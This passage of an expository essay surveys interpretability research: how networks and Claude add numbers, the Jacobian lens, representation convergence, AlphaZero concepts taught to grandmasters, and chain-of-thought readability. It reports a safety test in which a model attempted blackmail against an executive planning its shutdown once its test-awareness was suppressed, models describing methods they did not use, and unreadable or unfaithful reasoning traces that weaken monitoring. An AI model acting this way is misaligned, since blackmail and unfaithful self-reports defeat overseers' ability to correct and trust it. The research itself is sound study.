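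Knowing the method also let Nanda and colleagues explain the sudden improvement. They measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies throughout training, and found that the general method had been developing gradually long before the test results improved. The jump came when training removed the remaining memorised answers.

Nobody does sums this way, so the network differs from people. But a good secondary-school pupil could follow the whole explanation, and people do something a little like it when they add hours by moving round a clock face. As with Thompson's chip, the obstacle was a missing explanation, and in this case the researchers found almost all of it.

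### A similar network with a different method

An explanation of one network may not apply to another that does the same job. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to do modular addition and found that many used a different method from the one Nanda's team had identified. They call the method Nanda's team identified the Clock and the other the Pizza.

The Pizza also places both numbers on a circle, but it then uses the point halfway between them. On a clock face, the points halfway between 1 and 5, between 2 and 4, and between 8 and 10 all lie on the straight line that joins 3 and 9. Each of these pairs adds up to 6 on a clock, so the line identifies the sum. The method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 12 and 6, because the halfway point is then the centre, where all the lines cross. The networks often ran several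 imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, which can make up for this.

Small changes in a network's design could make it switch abruptly from one method to the other. This makes interpretability harder, because researchers who have explained one model cannot assume the next one works the same way, even if it gives the same answers. But the methods may have more in common than they seem to. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract procedure underlies them.

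### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Language models are much harder to study because they aren't trained only to add, and they may use the same weights for addition and other tasks. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that they use angles to add too. It cites earlier work on a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model, whose ability to add also depended on repeating patterns in how it represented numbers.

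In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe a different way to study Claude. They build a replacement model by swapping some of the least readable components for others that imitate them but are easier to interpret. They can then diagram how the steps in answering a particular question affect one another. Because the replacement is only an approximation, they have to check the diagram by altering the original model and seeing whether its answer changes as expected.

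In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this technique on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. When the model adds 36 and 59, it follows two paths in parallel. One estimates the rough size of the sum. The other works out that the last digit is 5, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

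When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1. This is probably because it learned to explain sums from text in which people explain them, but learned to do them by being corrected whenever it gave a wrong answer. Nothing in that process forces the explanation to match the calculation. A model can therefore describe a human method while using a different one, so its own account is weak evidence of how it works. The same doubt applies to the working that models write out before answering.

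This method of addition is only mildly strange. People also estimate sums and check last digits, though usually to catch mistakes in an answer they already have. Getting the answer by doing both at once, without carrying, is unusual. Once someone has described the method, anyone who can add can use it.

The same study also found that the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas by first representing Texas and then arriving at Austin. When it writes rhyming verse, it selects possible rhymes before it begins the line. These methods are less alien than the one it uses for sums, because a person might use them too.

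### What the lens of 2026 can read

Researchers can now see some of a model's unspoken steps without drawing a new diagram for each question. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the technique, called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

At each layer, a language model holds a long list of numbers for each piece of text. Changing these numbers slightly makes some words more likely to appear later in the model's output and others less likely. Researchers measured these effects over a thousand passages and averaged them to find what a pattern of numbers generally makes the model likely to write, whatever the passage is about. The resulting tool, called a lens, can convert the numbers in a middle layer into a ranked list of words for any new text.

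The team gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it correctly answered 49. The number 21 reached the top of the list first, 42 followed a few layers later, and 49 got there only in the final layers. A person would take the same steps in the same order. But the lens does not show how the model got from each step to the next, so the individual additions could still use parallel paths or angles. The researchers had less success changing answers by swapping small numbers in the list, and they think the model may calculate with such numbers somewhere the lens does not reach.

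The swaps worked better with other concepts. The model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the team replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the expected new answer in 70% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. This is much better evidence than a plausible-looking list of words, because it shows that the model uses the intermediate concept to reach its answer.

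The lens can also reveal things a model does not mention. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that learned of an executive's affair and then of his plan to shut the assistant down. While the model was still reading the emails, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 trials. After the researchers suppressed the patterns for these and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising the test, although it still refused in the great majority of trials without that recognition.

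Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns that the lens picks out the J-space. About 25 of them are active at any point, and they never make up more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal numbers. The team split the model's internal patterns for various concepts into two parts, and the J-space part held 6 to 7% of the variation. When the team asked the model to name what it was thinking of, swapping in another concept's J-space part put the new concept among the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the larger remainder. The J-space's share of the variation is therefore not a measure of how much of the model's behavior researchers can explain.

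The remainder still matters for other tasks. Given a passage with lines of similar length, the model breaks its own lines in about the right place, but no count of characters appears in the J-space. If someone asks for the length of a line, a number does appear there, and swapping it for another changes the answer. The model evidently has the information in both cases, but the lens can put it into words only in the second. When the researchers suppressed the strongest J-space patterns throughout the middle layers, accuracy on questions with several unspoken steps fell to almost zero, but the model did nearly as well as before on multiple-choice questions and at judging whether a text was positive or negative.

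Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists who developed the theory behind this comparison, propose that the small part of the brain's activity that people can report is available to many other processes at once. Anthropic invited them to comment on its research, and in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) they say that the research was still changing during their exchanges with the company, partly because of their questions. Their scrutiny is useful, but it doesn't replace having another laboratory repeat the experiments on models like Claude, whose weights only Anthropic can inspect.

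### How much remains unexplained

Nobody has a single figure for how much of a large model's behaviour remains unexplained. Any figure would depend on what researchers count and how detailed an explanation they require. They might count questions, internal patterns or the variation in the model's answers, and they might accept an outline of the steps or require every multiplication.

The available figures measure different things. In the small network that adds modulo 113, five cosines account for 95% of the variation in the scores. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues report that their diagrams gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the questions they tried. They chose the questions themselves, and even a satisfying diagram leaves out a lot, so this does not mean they explained a quarter of the model's behaviour. By any demanding standard, most of what a large model does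 remains unexplained.

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", a passage reproduced in the essay *Tracing Thought in Language Models*. The J-lens has since improved that understanding, but Gurnee and colleagues list several things it cannot do. Each pattern corresponds to a single item in the model's vocabulary, so a concept such as "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and one with no short name may not show up clearly at all. The lens also does not show how the concepts it lists fit together. In roughly the first third of the layers, it finds almost nothing that makes sense, and the researchers do not know whether the lens is at fault.

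Even in the middle layers, some of the lens's word lists mean nothing to the people reading them. These lists could be noise, or the model could be using a concept that has no one-word name, or one that people do not have. The lens cannot distinguish these possibilities because it produces only existing words. Its success therefore shows that a model like Claude does some of its reasoning in terms people know, but not that it does all of its reasoning that way.

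### Strange methods or easy cases

These studies support the optimistic view that people can understand strange methods by studying them patiently. Thompson's circuit looked impossible, but he and Layzell explained most of it. The network that adds modulo 113 looked like thousands of meaningless numbers until Nanda's team recognised the cosines in it. Claude's way of adding was surprising at first, but is easy to understand once described. All of these explanations used concepts people already had. The tools have also improved, from monitoring one chip's power consumption to reading words that a commercial language model represents but does not output.

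A sceptic can reply that researchers have solved only the easy cases. Addition has a right answer, and mathematicians understood the relevant trigonometry long before anyone trained a network, so the team knew what sort of pattern to look for. Nobody has a comparable theory of what makes a reply helpful or a legal argument persuasive. Researchers are also more likely to publish an account of a network's method if they managed to understand it. If a network used a concept foreign to people, current tools would probably return what looked like noise.

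As the sceptic argues, these cases show little about the rest of a large model's behaviour. Two-digit addition is a tiny part of what Claude does, and explaining it reveals little about tasks that nobody can define precisely. But that doesn't mean the remaining cases are beyond human understanding. Size is also an unreliable guide to how hard a system is to understand. Researchers worked out nearly all of the far larger network's method, while nobody could explain one part of the 32-cell circuit.

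The two readings lead to different predictions about harder cases. If researchers can generally understand strange methods by studying them, they should be able to explain abilities they had no prior theory for and predict how a model will behave in situations they have not tried. If this works only for the easy cases, their explanations should continue to cover only tasks that people already knew how to describe. The strongest evidence for the optimistic reading would be a concept that was new to the researchers and that they learned well enough to use.

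## Whether people and machines form the same concepts

Knowing how many concepts people and machines share helps in looking for concepts that only machines have. Some researchers expect people and machines to share more concepts as machines improve, because both learn about the same world. If these researchers are right, the most capable machines will be the least alien. Much of the evidence only compares machines with each other, so it needs to be read alongside studies that include people.

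### Comparing networks by their neighbours

Two networks' representations are hard to compare directly. Each network encodes a photograph as a list of numbers, but the lists may have different lengths, and the fifth number in one need not correspond to the fifth in the other. Researchers instead find each item's neighbours, the items with the most similar lists, within each network and count how often the two networks give the same neighbours.

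Suppose a vision network processes photographs of six things and a language network processes captions for the same photographs. For each thing, the table shows which of the other five each network places closest to it.

| Item | Closest photograph | Closest caption | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Wolf | Cat | No |
| Wolf | Dog | Dog | Yes |
| Cat | Dog | Dog | Yes |
| Van | Ambulance | Ambulance | Yes |
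| Ambulance | Van | Fire engine | No |
| Fire engine | Ambulance | Ambulance | Yes |

The networks agree on four items out of six, a score of 0.67. Two unrelated networks would agree on about one item in five. Both disagreements are reasonable. A dog looks like a wolf, but people write about dogs and cats as pets. An ambulance looks like a van but does the same sort of work as a fire engine.

If the measure counts the two closest items instead of one, both networks pick the other two animals for every animal and the other two vehicles for every vehicle. They now score a perfect 1, although the networks have not changed. They agree completely on which things are animals and which are vehicles, but only partly on how to arrange the things within each group. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the measure also ignores distance. Two networks could score 1 even if dogs and cats were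 almost identical in one and far apart in the other.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks grow, those trained on photographs and those trained on sentences will come to share one statistical model of reality. The title refers to Plato, who compared ordinary experience to watching shadows on the wall of a cave. The paper treats photographs and sentences as shadows of this kind, cast by a single reality.

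"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons why different networks may come to represent the world in similar ways. The more tasks a network is trained on, the fewer representations work well for all of them. If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to find it. Networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, which narrows the possibilities further.

The mathematical version of the argument concerns networks that learn to place two things close together when they often occur together. Suppose gulls appear in 10% of scenes and beaches in 10%. By chance alone, they would appear together in 1% of scenes, but they appear together in 5%, five times as often. The measure of similarity is the logarithm of this ratio, called pointwise mutual information. If every scene had one photograph and one sentence, and each recorded the scene completely, the ratio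 would be five in both the photographs and the sentences, so a network trained on either would learn the same similarities.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real sentences leave out most of a scene. They doubt that language can fully describe a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". But the idea works surprisingly well for colour. Networks trained only on text arrange colours roughly as people perceive them, and so does a calculation based on which colours occur together in photographs.

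Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly. They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours in the vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model, then measured the overlap. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of the ten neighbours. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 of a neighbour. The team left open whether 0.16 shows strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

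The hypothesis challenges the argument that machine minds will probably be alien because human minds fill a small region of the space of possible minds. If success at many tasks leads different learners towards the same representation, a machine could come to represent the world much as people do without anyone intending it. But Huh and colleagues suggest that some of the convergence may exist because developers like to imitate human reasoning. They also restrict their claim to systems that do many things well, since a specialised system may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality. Martin expected machines to exceed people only in narrow ways, so the hypothesis may not apply to the machines he had in mind even if it is true.

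### Agreement on categories but not on details

Two studies from 2026 show that the networks agree less than the original results suggested. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that large networks can look alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Some measures give higher similarity scores when networks represent each input with a longer list of numbers, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck.

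To correct for this, the team repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the photographs, and recalculated the score each time. This showed how high a score could get by luck. Suppose 95% of the shuffled scores were below 0.2. A real score of 0.3 would be 0.1 above that level out of a possible 0.8, so its corrected value would be 0.125.

The team applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of the overall arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. More capable language models increasingly matched vision models in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues named this weaker claim after Aristotle, Plato's student. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation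 Hypothesis?* (2026) warns that the contrast is hard to interpret, because the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also questioned the agreement on neighbours. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, two networks may pick the same neighbour for a car because the set contains only one other car. With millions of pictures, the vision network can pick a car photographed from the same angle while the language network picks a caption about the same make of car, so their choices no longer match, though both are sensible.

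When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the ten-neighbour score for agreement between vision and language networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so using more data does not fully explain the drop. Agreement between vision and language stayed stable only when the team replaced the fixed ten neighbours with the closest 1% of the collection, which is about ten items in a collection of 1,024. They conclude that Gröger's team had also measured agreement about broad categories, as in the six-item example, where the networks agreed about animals and vehicles but not about dogs and wolves.

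Longer captions bring the two kinds of network closer together, but the improvement stops at 100 to 250 words and does not solve the problem. Better language models also seem to help less than they used to. When the team ranked 55 models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the recent ones did not continue the original trend, although it partly continued on two older measures of language ability.

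Koepke and colleagues prefer the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. A tick's world is largely warmth and a bat's is largely echoes, and the two only partly overlap. This idea fits the current evidence better than the idea of a single shared representation, at least for networks trained separately on pictures and text.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not settled what the networks are converging on, and that alignment scores depend on the test data as well as the networks. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structure does not show that networks represent reality, because they might share a spurious pattern. For instance, the Go programs that lose encircled groups share a weakness that a human amateur does not have.

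### Which of three things does not belong

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if brains also learn a representation of reality, whatever makes networks resemble one another should make them resemble brains too. Comparing a network with a brain requires a scanner, but psychologists can compare concepts with a much simpler task. They show someone photographs of three objects, such as an abacus, a beetle and a bison, and ask which is least like the other two.

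When people pick the odd one out of three objects, the third object changes which similarities are relevant. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. If the third object is a table, the tomato and milk go together because both are food. If it is wine, the milk may go with the wine because both are drinks, leaving the tomato as the odd one out. Many such choices reveal which properties people use to compare things.

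The largest collection of these choices comes from a project called THINGS. It contains 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). The objects can form more than a billion sets of three, so the collection covers fewer than one in 200 of those sets. Researchers can work out a network's choice from how similar its representations of the three objects are. If the beetle and the bison have a similarity of 0.6, and neither has a similarity above 0.2 to the abacus, the network's odd one out is the abacus.

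No model can predict every human choice, because people disagree. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates from this disagreement that even an ideal model would be right only about 68% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The representations it took from language models could predict people's choices but did not reach that limit. The comparison is demanding because the people had looked at photographs, while the models had only words.

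A team led by Changde Du collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements from language models, including one that could process images, and published the results in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025. The team summarised the choices with 66 dimensions, each a property that objects have to varying degrees. People could interpret these dimensions, which grouped objects much as human judgements do. The match was not exact, but the study is good evidence that language models sort everyday objects largely by properties people recognise.

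A study by Florian Mahner and colleagues, published in the same journal that year, was less reassuring. It found that a network trained to classify photographs relied more on how things looked, whereas people relied more on what things were. A direct comparison also revealed substantial differences in some of the network's dimensions that had at first seemed to match human categories. The two studies are compatible because they examined different machines. Unlike a network that only sorts photographs, a language model learns from what people write about objects, including what the objects are for.

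Making a model larger doesn't reliably make its concepts more human. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, 2025) compared more than 75 models on the odd-one-out task. One of the best predictors of a human-like result was whether developers had trained the model further to follow instructions. Neither the number of weights nor training on images as well as text mattered much. This counts against the simplest version of the Platonic hypothesis, in which scale alone would make models resemble people. It suggests that models become more like people partly because developers train them to be useful to people.

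Developers can also add human structure deliberately. In Nature in 2025, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues argued that vision models capture only some of the levels at which people organise concepts well. People know that two breeds of dog are very similar, and that a fish has more in common with a dog, another animal, than with a lorry. The team trained one model to imitate human odd-one-out choices and used it to adjust the representations of other vision models. The adjusted models matched human judgements better and did better on various tasks, including with pictures unlike those in their training.

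That result gives some support to the idea behind the Platonic hypothesis, since human concepts proved useful to machines too. But the networks had not learned this structure through their ordinary training, and someone had to give it to them.

Odd-one-out studies are better at finding concepts that machines share with people than concepts that people lack. They use everyday objects that people have names for, and they score a machine by how well it agrees with people. If a machine used a concept that people lack, its choices would look like errors.

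### Patterns that people cannot see

Networks can make good use of patterns that people cannot see. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues took ordinary photographs in categories such as dogs and cats and altered the pixels too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change a trained network's answer, for example from "dog" to "cat". They then labelled each altered photograph with the network's wrong answer and trained a new network on the result. To a person, the training photographs looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats.

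When the team tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels, it did far better than guessing. It must have learned from the invisible changes, because nothing else in the altered pictures connected them with their new labels. So the changes contained patterns that people do not use, but that also occur in real photographs of cats and help to identify them.

These networks clearly differ from people, but this does not show that their patterns are beyond human understanding. People cannot see the ultraviolet markings that guide bees to flowers, yet biologists photograph and study them. Ilyas's team was likewise able to define the hidden patterns, produce them on demand and measure their effects. Developers can also make a network rely less on such patterns by adding correctly labelled altered pictures to its training, though this usually makes it somewhat less accurate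 on ordinary pictures.

Another way to compare people with machines is to check whether they make errors on the same items. Suppose a person and a network each classify 80 out of 100 blurred photographs correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on about 64 photographs and both wrong on about 4, so they would match on about 68. If they match on many more than that, the same photographs are probably difficult for both.

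In 2021 Robert Geirhos and colleagues used this approach on distorted pictures. The best networks matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the tests, but they still made different errors from people. Networks of quite different kinds tended to make the same errors as one another. This matters for the Platonic hypothesis because networks may be converging on one another without converging on people. The gap between people and networks was often smaller when the networks had trained on far more data. Developers have built much larger models in the five years since, so the results are a poor guide to the current gap.

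### What Go players learned from machines

Some machine knowledge seems to have been new to people. At move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where human players would rarely have considered such a move. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

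A year later Ke Jie, then the world's top player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" (quoted in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*). He was talking about AlphaGo Master, which later lost 89 out of 100 games to AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned entirely by playing against itself. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero's rating as 5,185, while no human has ever passed 3,900. By the standard rating formula, a human at 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

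People may be able to understand a move even if they rarely play it, and research on Go suggests that they could learn a good deal from machines. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, describes earlier research by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of human Go moves stayed roughly constant until a free program of this type appeared in 2017. Move quality then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players improved more than older ones.

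A natural experiment makes the programs a more likely cause of such a rise than better teaching or stronger competition. Go players serving in the South Korean army had no access to the new program, and their play did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did improve significantly.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues reported in 2023 that human players had also become more inventive, especially in the opening, and that newer moves tended to be better. Some of these moves may have been copied from programs. A player can memorise a program's opening without knowing why it works, so better play does not prove that anyone has learned the program's concepts.

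Human Go play was becoming more like machine play long before strong Go programs existed. When researchers tested a program similar to AlphaGo Zero on human games from the past 300 years, it chose the same moves as the players more often in more recent games. This agreement rose much faster after 2017. The earlier rise cannot come from people imitating machines, so it suggests that people and programs had been discovering some of the same things about Go independently.

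### Finding chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which applies AlphaGo Zero's way of learning to chess and other games, is a better test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts. It never saw a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read accurately from its network. This is better evidence of convergence than anything from language models, because AlphaZero could not have picked up the concepts from people. The finding leaves open what else the network contains.

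In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find concepts that people did not have and teach them to grandmasters. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve knowledge the program had acquired late in training.

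For each position, AlphaZero's search compares many possible continuations. The team took the continuation it chose and some that it rejected, and recorded the network's internal numbers at each step. They then looked for a small set of those numbers that, with suitable weights, added up to more at every step of the chosen continuation. Suppose there were only three numbers and two steps:

| | Chosen continuation | Rejected continuation |
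|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 4, 1, 6 | 2, 1, 7 |
| Step 2 | 5, 3, 6 | 3, 4, 2 |

Only the first number is higher in the chosen continuation at both steps, so it could represent something AlphaZero was trying to increase. One of the layers the team searched has 16,384 numbers, and a concept may combine several of them. For plans that work by avoiding something, the team looked for a total that was lower in the chosen continuation.

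The procedure produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and ones that applied to a single position. The team therefore checked whether a weaker player could learn each concept from examples. This was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the example positions. It studied some of the examples and was then tested on others. It learned the concept faster from the examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, so the improvement did not come only from having a stronger teacher. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

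Next, the team checked whether the remaining concepts were new to people. They ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network and extracted a set of basic patterns from each. They counted a concept as new if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced it more accurately than the human ones did. The test removed another 27.1% of concepts. It is a reasonable filter, but it doesn't prove that a concept is new to people, because it uses AlphaZero's network to represent human chess. Grandmasters may also know ideas that seldom appear in their games.

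In a position illustrating one of the surviving concepts, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square in front of his king's side. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, where a black pawn could attack it, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour draws the pawn forward and weakens the defence of Black's king, though it seems to waste a move. Several moves later, White can give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. This sacrifice leaves White better off because the pawn has advanced, and would lose if the pawn were still on its old square.

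### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested 13 concepts on four of the world's best players. They do not name the players, but *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, gives their names as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player received a different set of three or four concepts, with no overlap between sets, and solved about four puzzles per concept in each round.

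In the first round, the players tried to find the best move in each puzzle without help. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers did not tell them which puzzles shared a concept or describe the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
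|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

(The paper gives the last gain as 6 points, which would be correct for 7 out of 16.) Together, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

Schut and colleagues call the average gain statistically significant but rightly describe the study as only a proof of concept. If coin tosses had decided whether each of the ten scores that changed went up or down, at least eight would have gone up about one time in 18. With so few puzzles, a slightly easier second set could also explain much of a player's gain, even though the team assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random.

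The paper describes no control group of players who practised on other puzzles, so it is hard to tell whether the grandmasters learned particular concepts or just learned to expect strange moves. Player 1, for example, missed all twelve of the first puzzles and so had reason to distrust his or her first idea in the next twelve. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for surprising moves. The early version of AlphaZero was also trained on random positions for comparison, so the evidence that it learned the concepts is stronger than the evidence that the grandmasters did.

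It is also debatable how new the concepts are. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess, and what is new is combining them in positions where a human player would not think to do so. The grandmasters called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural", but they could follow AlphaZero's plans once they had seen them. This looks more like a new use of human concepts than a concept people could not have formed before.

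Nobody has said exactly what the concepts are. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what the puzzles for a single concept have in common, and that any description in words may oversimplify the concept. On one concept, a grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two. If that was learning and not luck, the player came to recognise something that neither the player nor the researchers could fully explain, as a wine taster may learn to identify a region before being able to describe its taste.

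The study cannot show whether AlphaZero has concepts that people are unable to learn. The researchers kept only concepts that another program could learn from examples and that a short list of internal numbers could represent, and they taught these to grandmasters, who were unusually likely to succeed. Google DeepMind has not released AlphaZero, but the open-source program Lc0 has the same design, so other researchers could use it to run a similar study with more players and a control group, which this study lacked.

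## Whether the written reasoning of language models stays readable

AlphaZero could not explain its moves to the grandmasters. Language models look much less alien in this respect, because they write out their working in ordinary words, called the chain of thought, before they answer a hard question. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) notes that people might hope to understand language models more easily than other kinds of AI, because these models read and write human language.

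A language model's written reasoning can be a story made up afterwards, as when Claude added 36 and 59 one way and then described the method taught in school, but on hard tasks it can be part of the calculation. Most people can multiply 7 by 8 in their heads but need paper for 7,319 × 8,467, and anyone who reads the paper can follow what they did. A language model passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, so it can take only so many steps in a row. To go further, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work showing that models need the text for sufficiently difficult tasks and so have to reveal their reasoning.

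A language model's written reasoning is good evidence against alien intelligence only if the model writes it in language people understand and the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. Both conditions have become less reliable since 2025.

### Readable, faithful and complete

Suppose a traveller asks a model which of two trains to take and mentions she prefers the morning one. The model recommends the morning train, partly because it is faster and partly because she prefers it. Before answering, the model might write any of the following.

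| Chain of thought | Readable | Faithful | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is faster, and she prefers it." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "It is faster." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "It is cheaper." | Yes | No | No |
| Private abbreviations for speed and preference | No | Yes | Yes |

A chain of thought is readable if a person can parse it, faithful if the reasons in it determined the answer, and complete if it leaves out nothing that mattered. Researchers often use "faithful" to mean both faithful and complete. A model's *monitorability* is how well someone watching it can work out what it is doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which makes it more monitorable than one that leaves this out.

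An unreadable text might express a concept that people lack, or it might be shorthand that they could learn quickly. An unfaithful text is a bigger problem for judging how alien a model is, because the model can write ordinary human sentences while using a method that no human would use.

### How rewards change the language

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* quotes Google DeepMind researchers' explanation of why a model's written reasoning is readable. A model predicts human text best if it uses words with their usual meanings, and it continues to use them that way in its chain of thought.

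Later training can weaken the habit of reasoning in readable language. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely. Suppose the model succeeds in six attempts out of ten, and the word "marinade" happens to appear in four of the successes and one of the failures. Training will tend to make "marinade" more likely, although it has nothing to do with the problem. Over thousands of problems, such accidents should mostly cancel out. But if the model uses the word in a helpful way, perhaps as a signal to check the last step, training will preserve that use regardless of the word's ordinary meaning. If developers also penalise long answers to save computing time, training will favour abbreviations.

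An early example came in January 2025 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had trained a model called R1-Zero mainly by rewarding correct answers, without first showing it examples of good written reasoning. The model became good at mathematics, but its written reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. For the next version, R1, the company added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. R1's reasoning was easier to read, but the company reported a slight loss of performance. Bilingual people also switch languages in the middle of a thought, and a reader who knew the languages could follow the switches, so the mixing itself is not very alien.

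In September 2025, Apollo Research, a safety testing organisation, and OpenAI published stranger chains of thought, in which OpenAI's o3 model repeatedly used English words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions", often where they made no grammatical sense. Readers can guess only some of the meanings from context. R1-Zero appears to have stayed more readable than o3 even though DeepSeek did little to keep it readable, which suggests that training on answers does not inevitably produce this kind of language.

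### Whether the strange text helped

People who cannot read a model's strange text are missing part of its reasoning only if the model needs that text to get the right answer. Jose reported in a 2025 paper that several reasoning models sometimes wrote illegible chains of thought and seemed to get some use out of them. He tested R1 by asking it 100 difficult science questions, three times each, and having another model grade how hard its text was to read.

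*R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeats the R1 experiment with Jose's code. The main difference was which company ran the model. R1's weights are public, so many companies offer it, and some may set it up badly.

| | Jose's run | The repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Texts scoring 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 37% | 41% |
| Incorrect answers | 40% | 29% |

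In Jose's run, 42 of the 60 least legible texts led to wrong answers. On the questions that had produced the most gibberish, the model was wrong 78% of the time in his run but 48% of the time in the repeat. The most likely explanation is that much of the gibberish came from a faulty installation, which also made the model worse at science.

Jose accepted most of this criticism and wrote that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He reasonably objected that illegible text might still help a model, even if legible text would help it more. In another of his experiments, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legible attempts were hardly more likely to be right than illegible ones. He also thought that his results for Qwen models depended less on which company ran the models, though he was not confident.

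A comment in the forum discussion *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* suggests that such mixed results could come from testing models at different stages of training. A model might first produce gibberish by accident, then start to use it in ways that ordinary words could replace, and only later come to depend on it. This is only a hypothesis, but researchers could test it by replacing the gibberish with plain language at several points in training and checking whether the model's answers get worse.

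### Whether the text gives the real reasons

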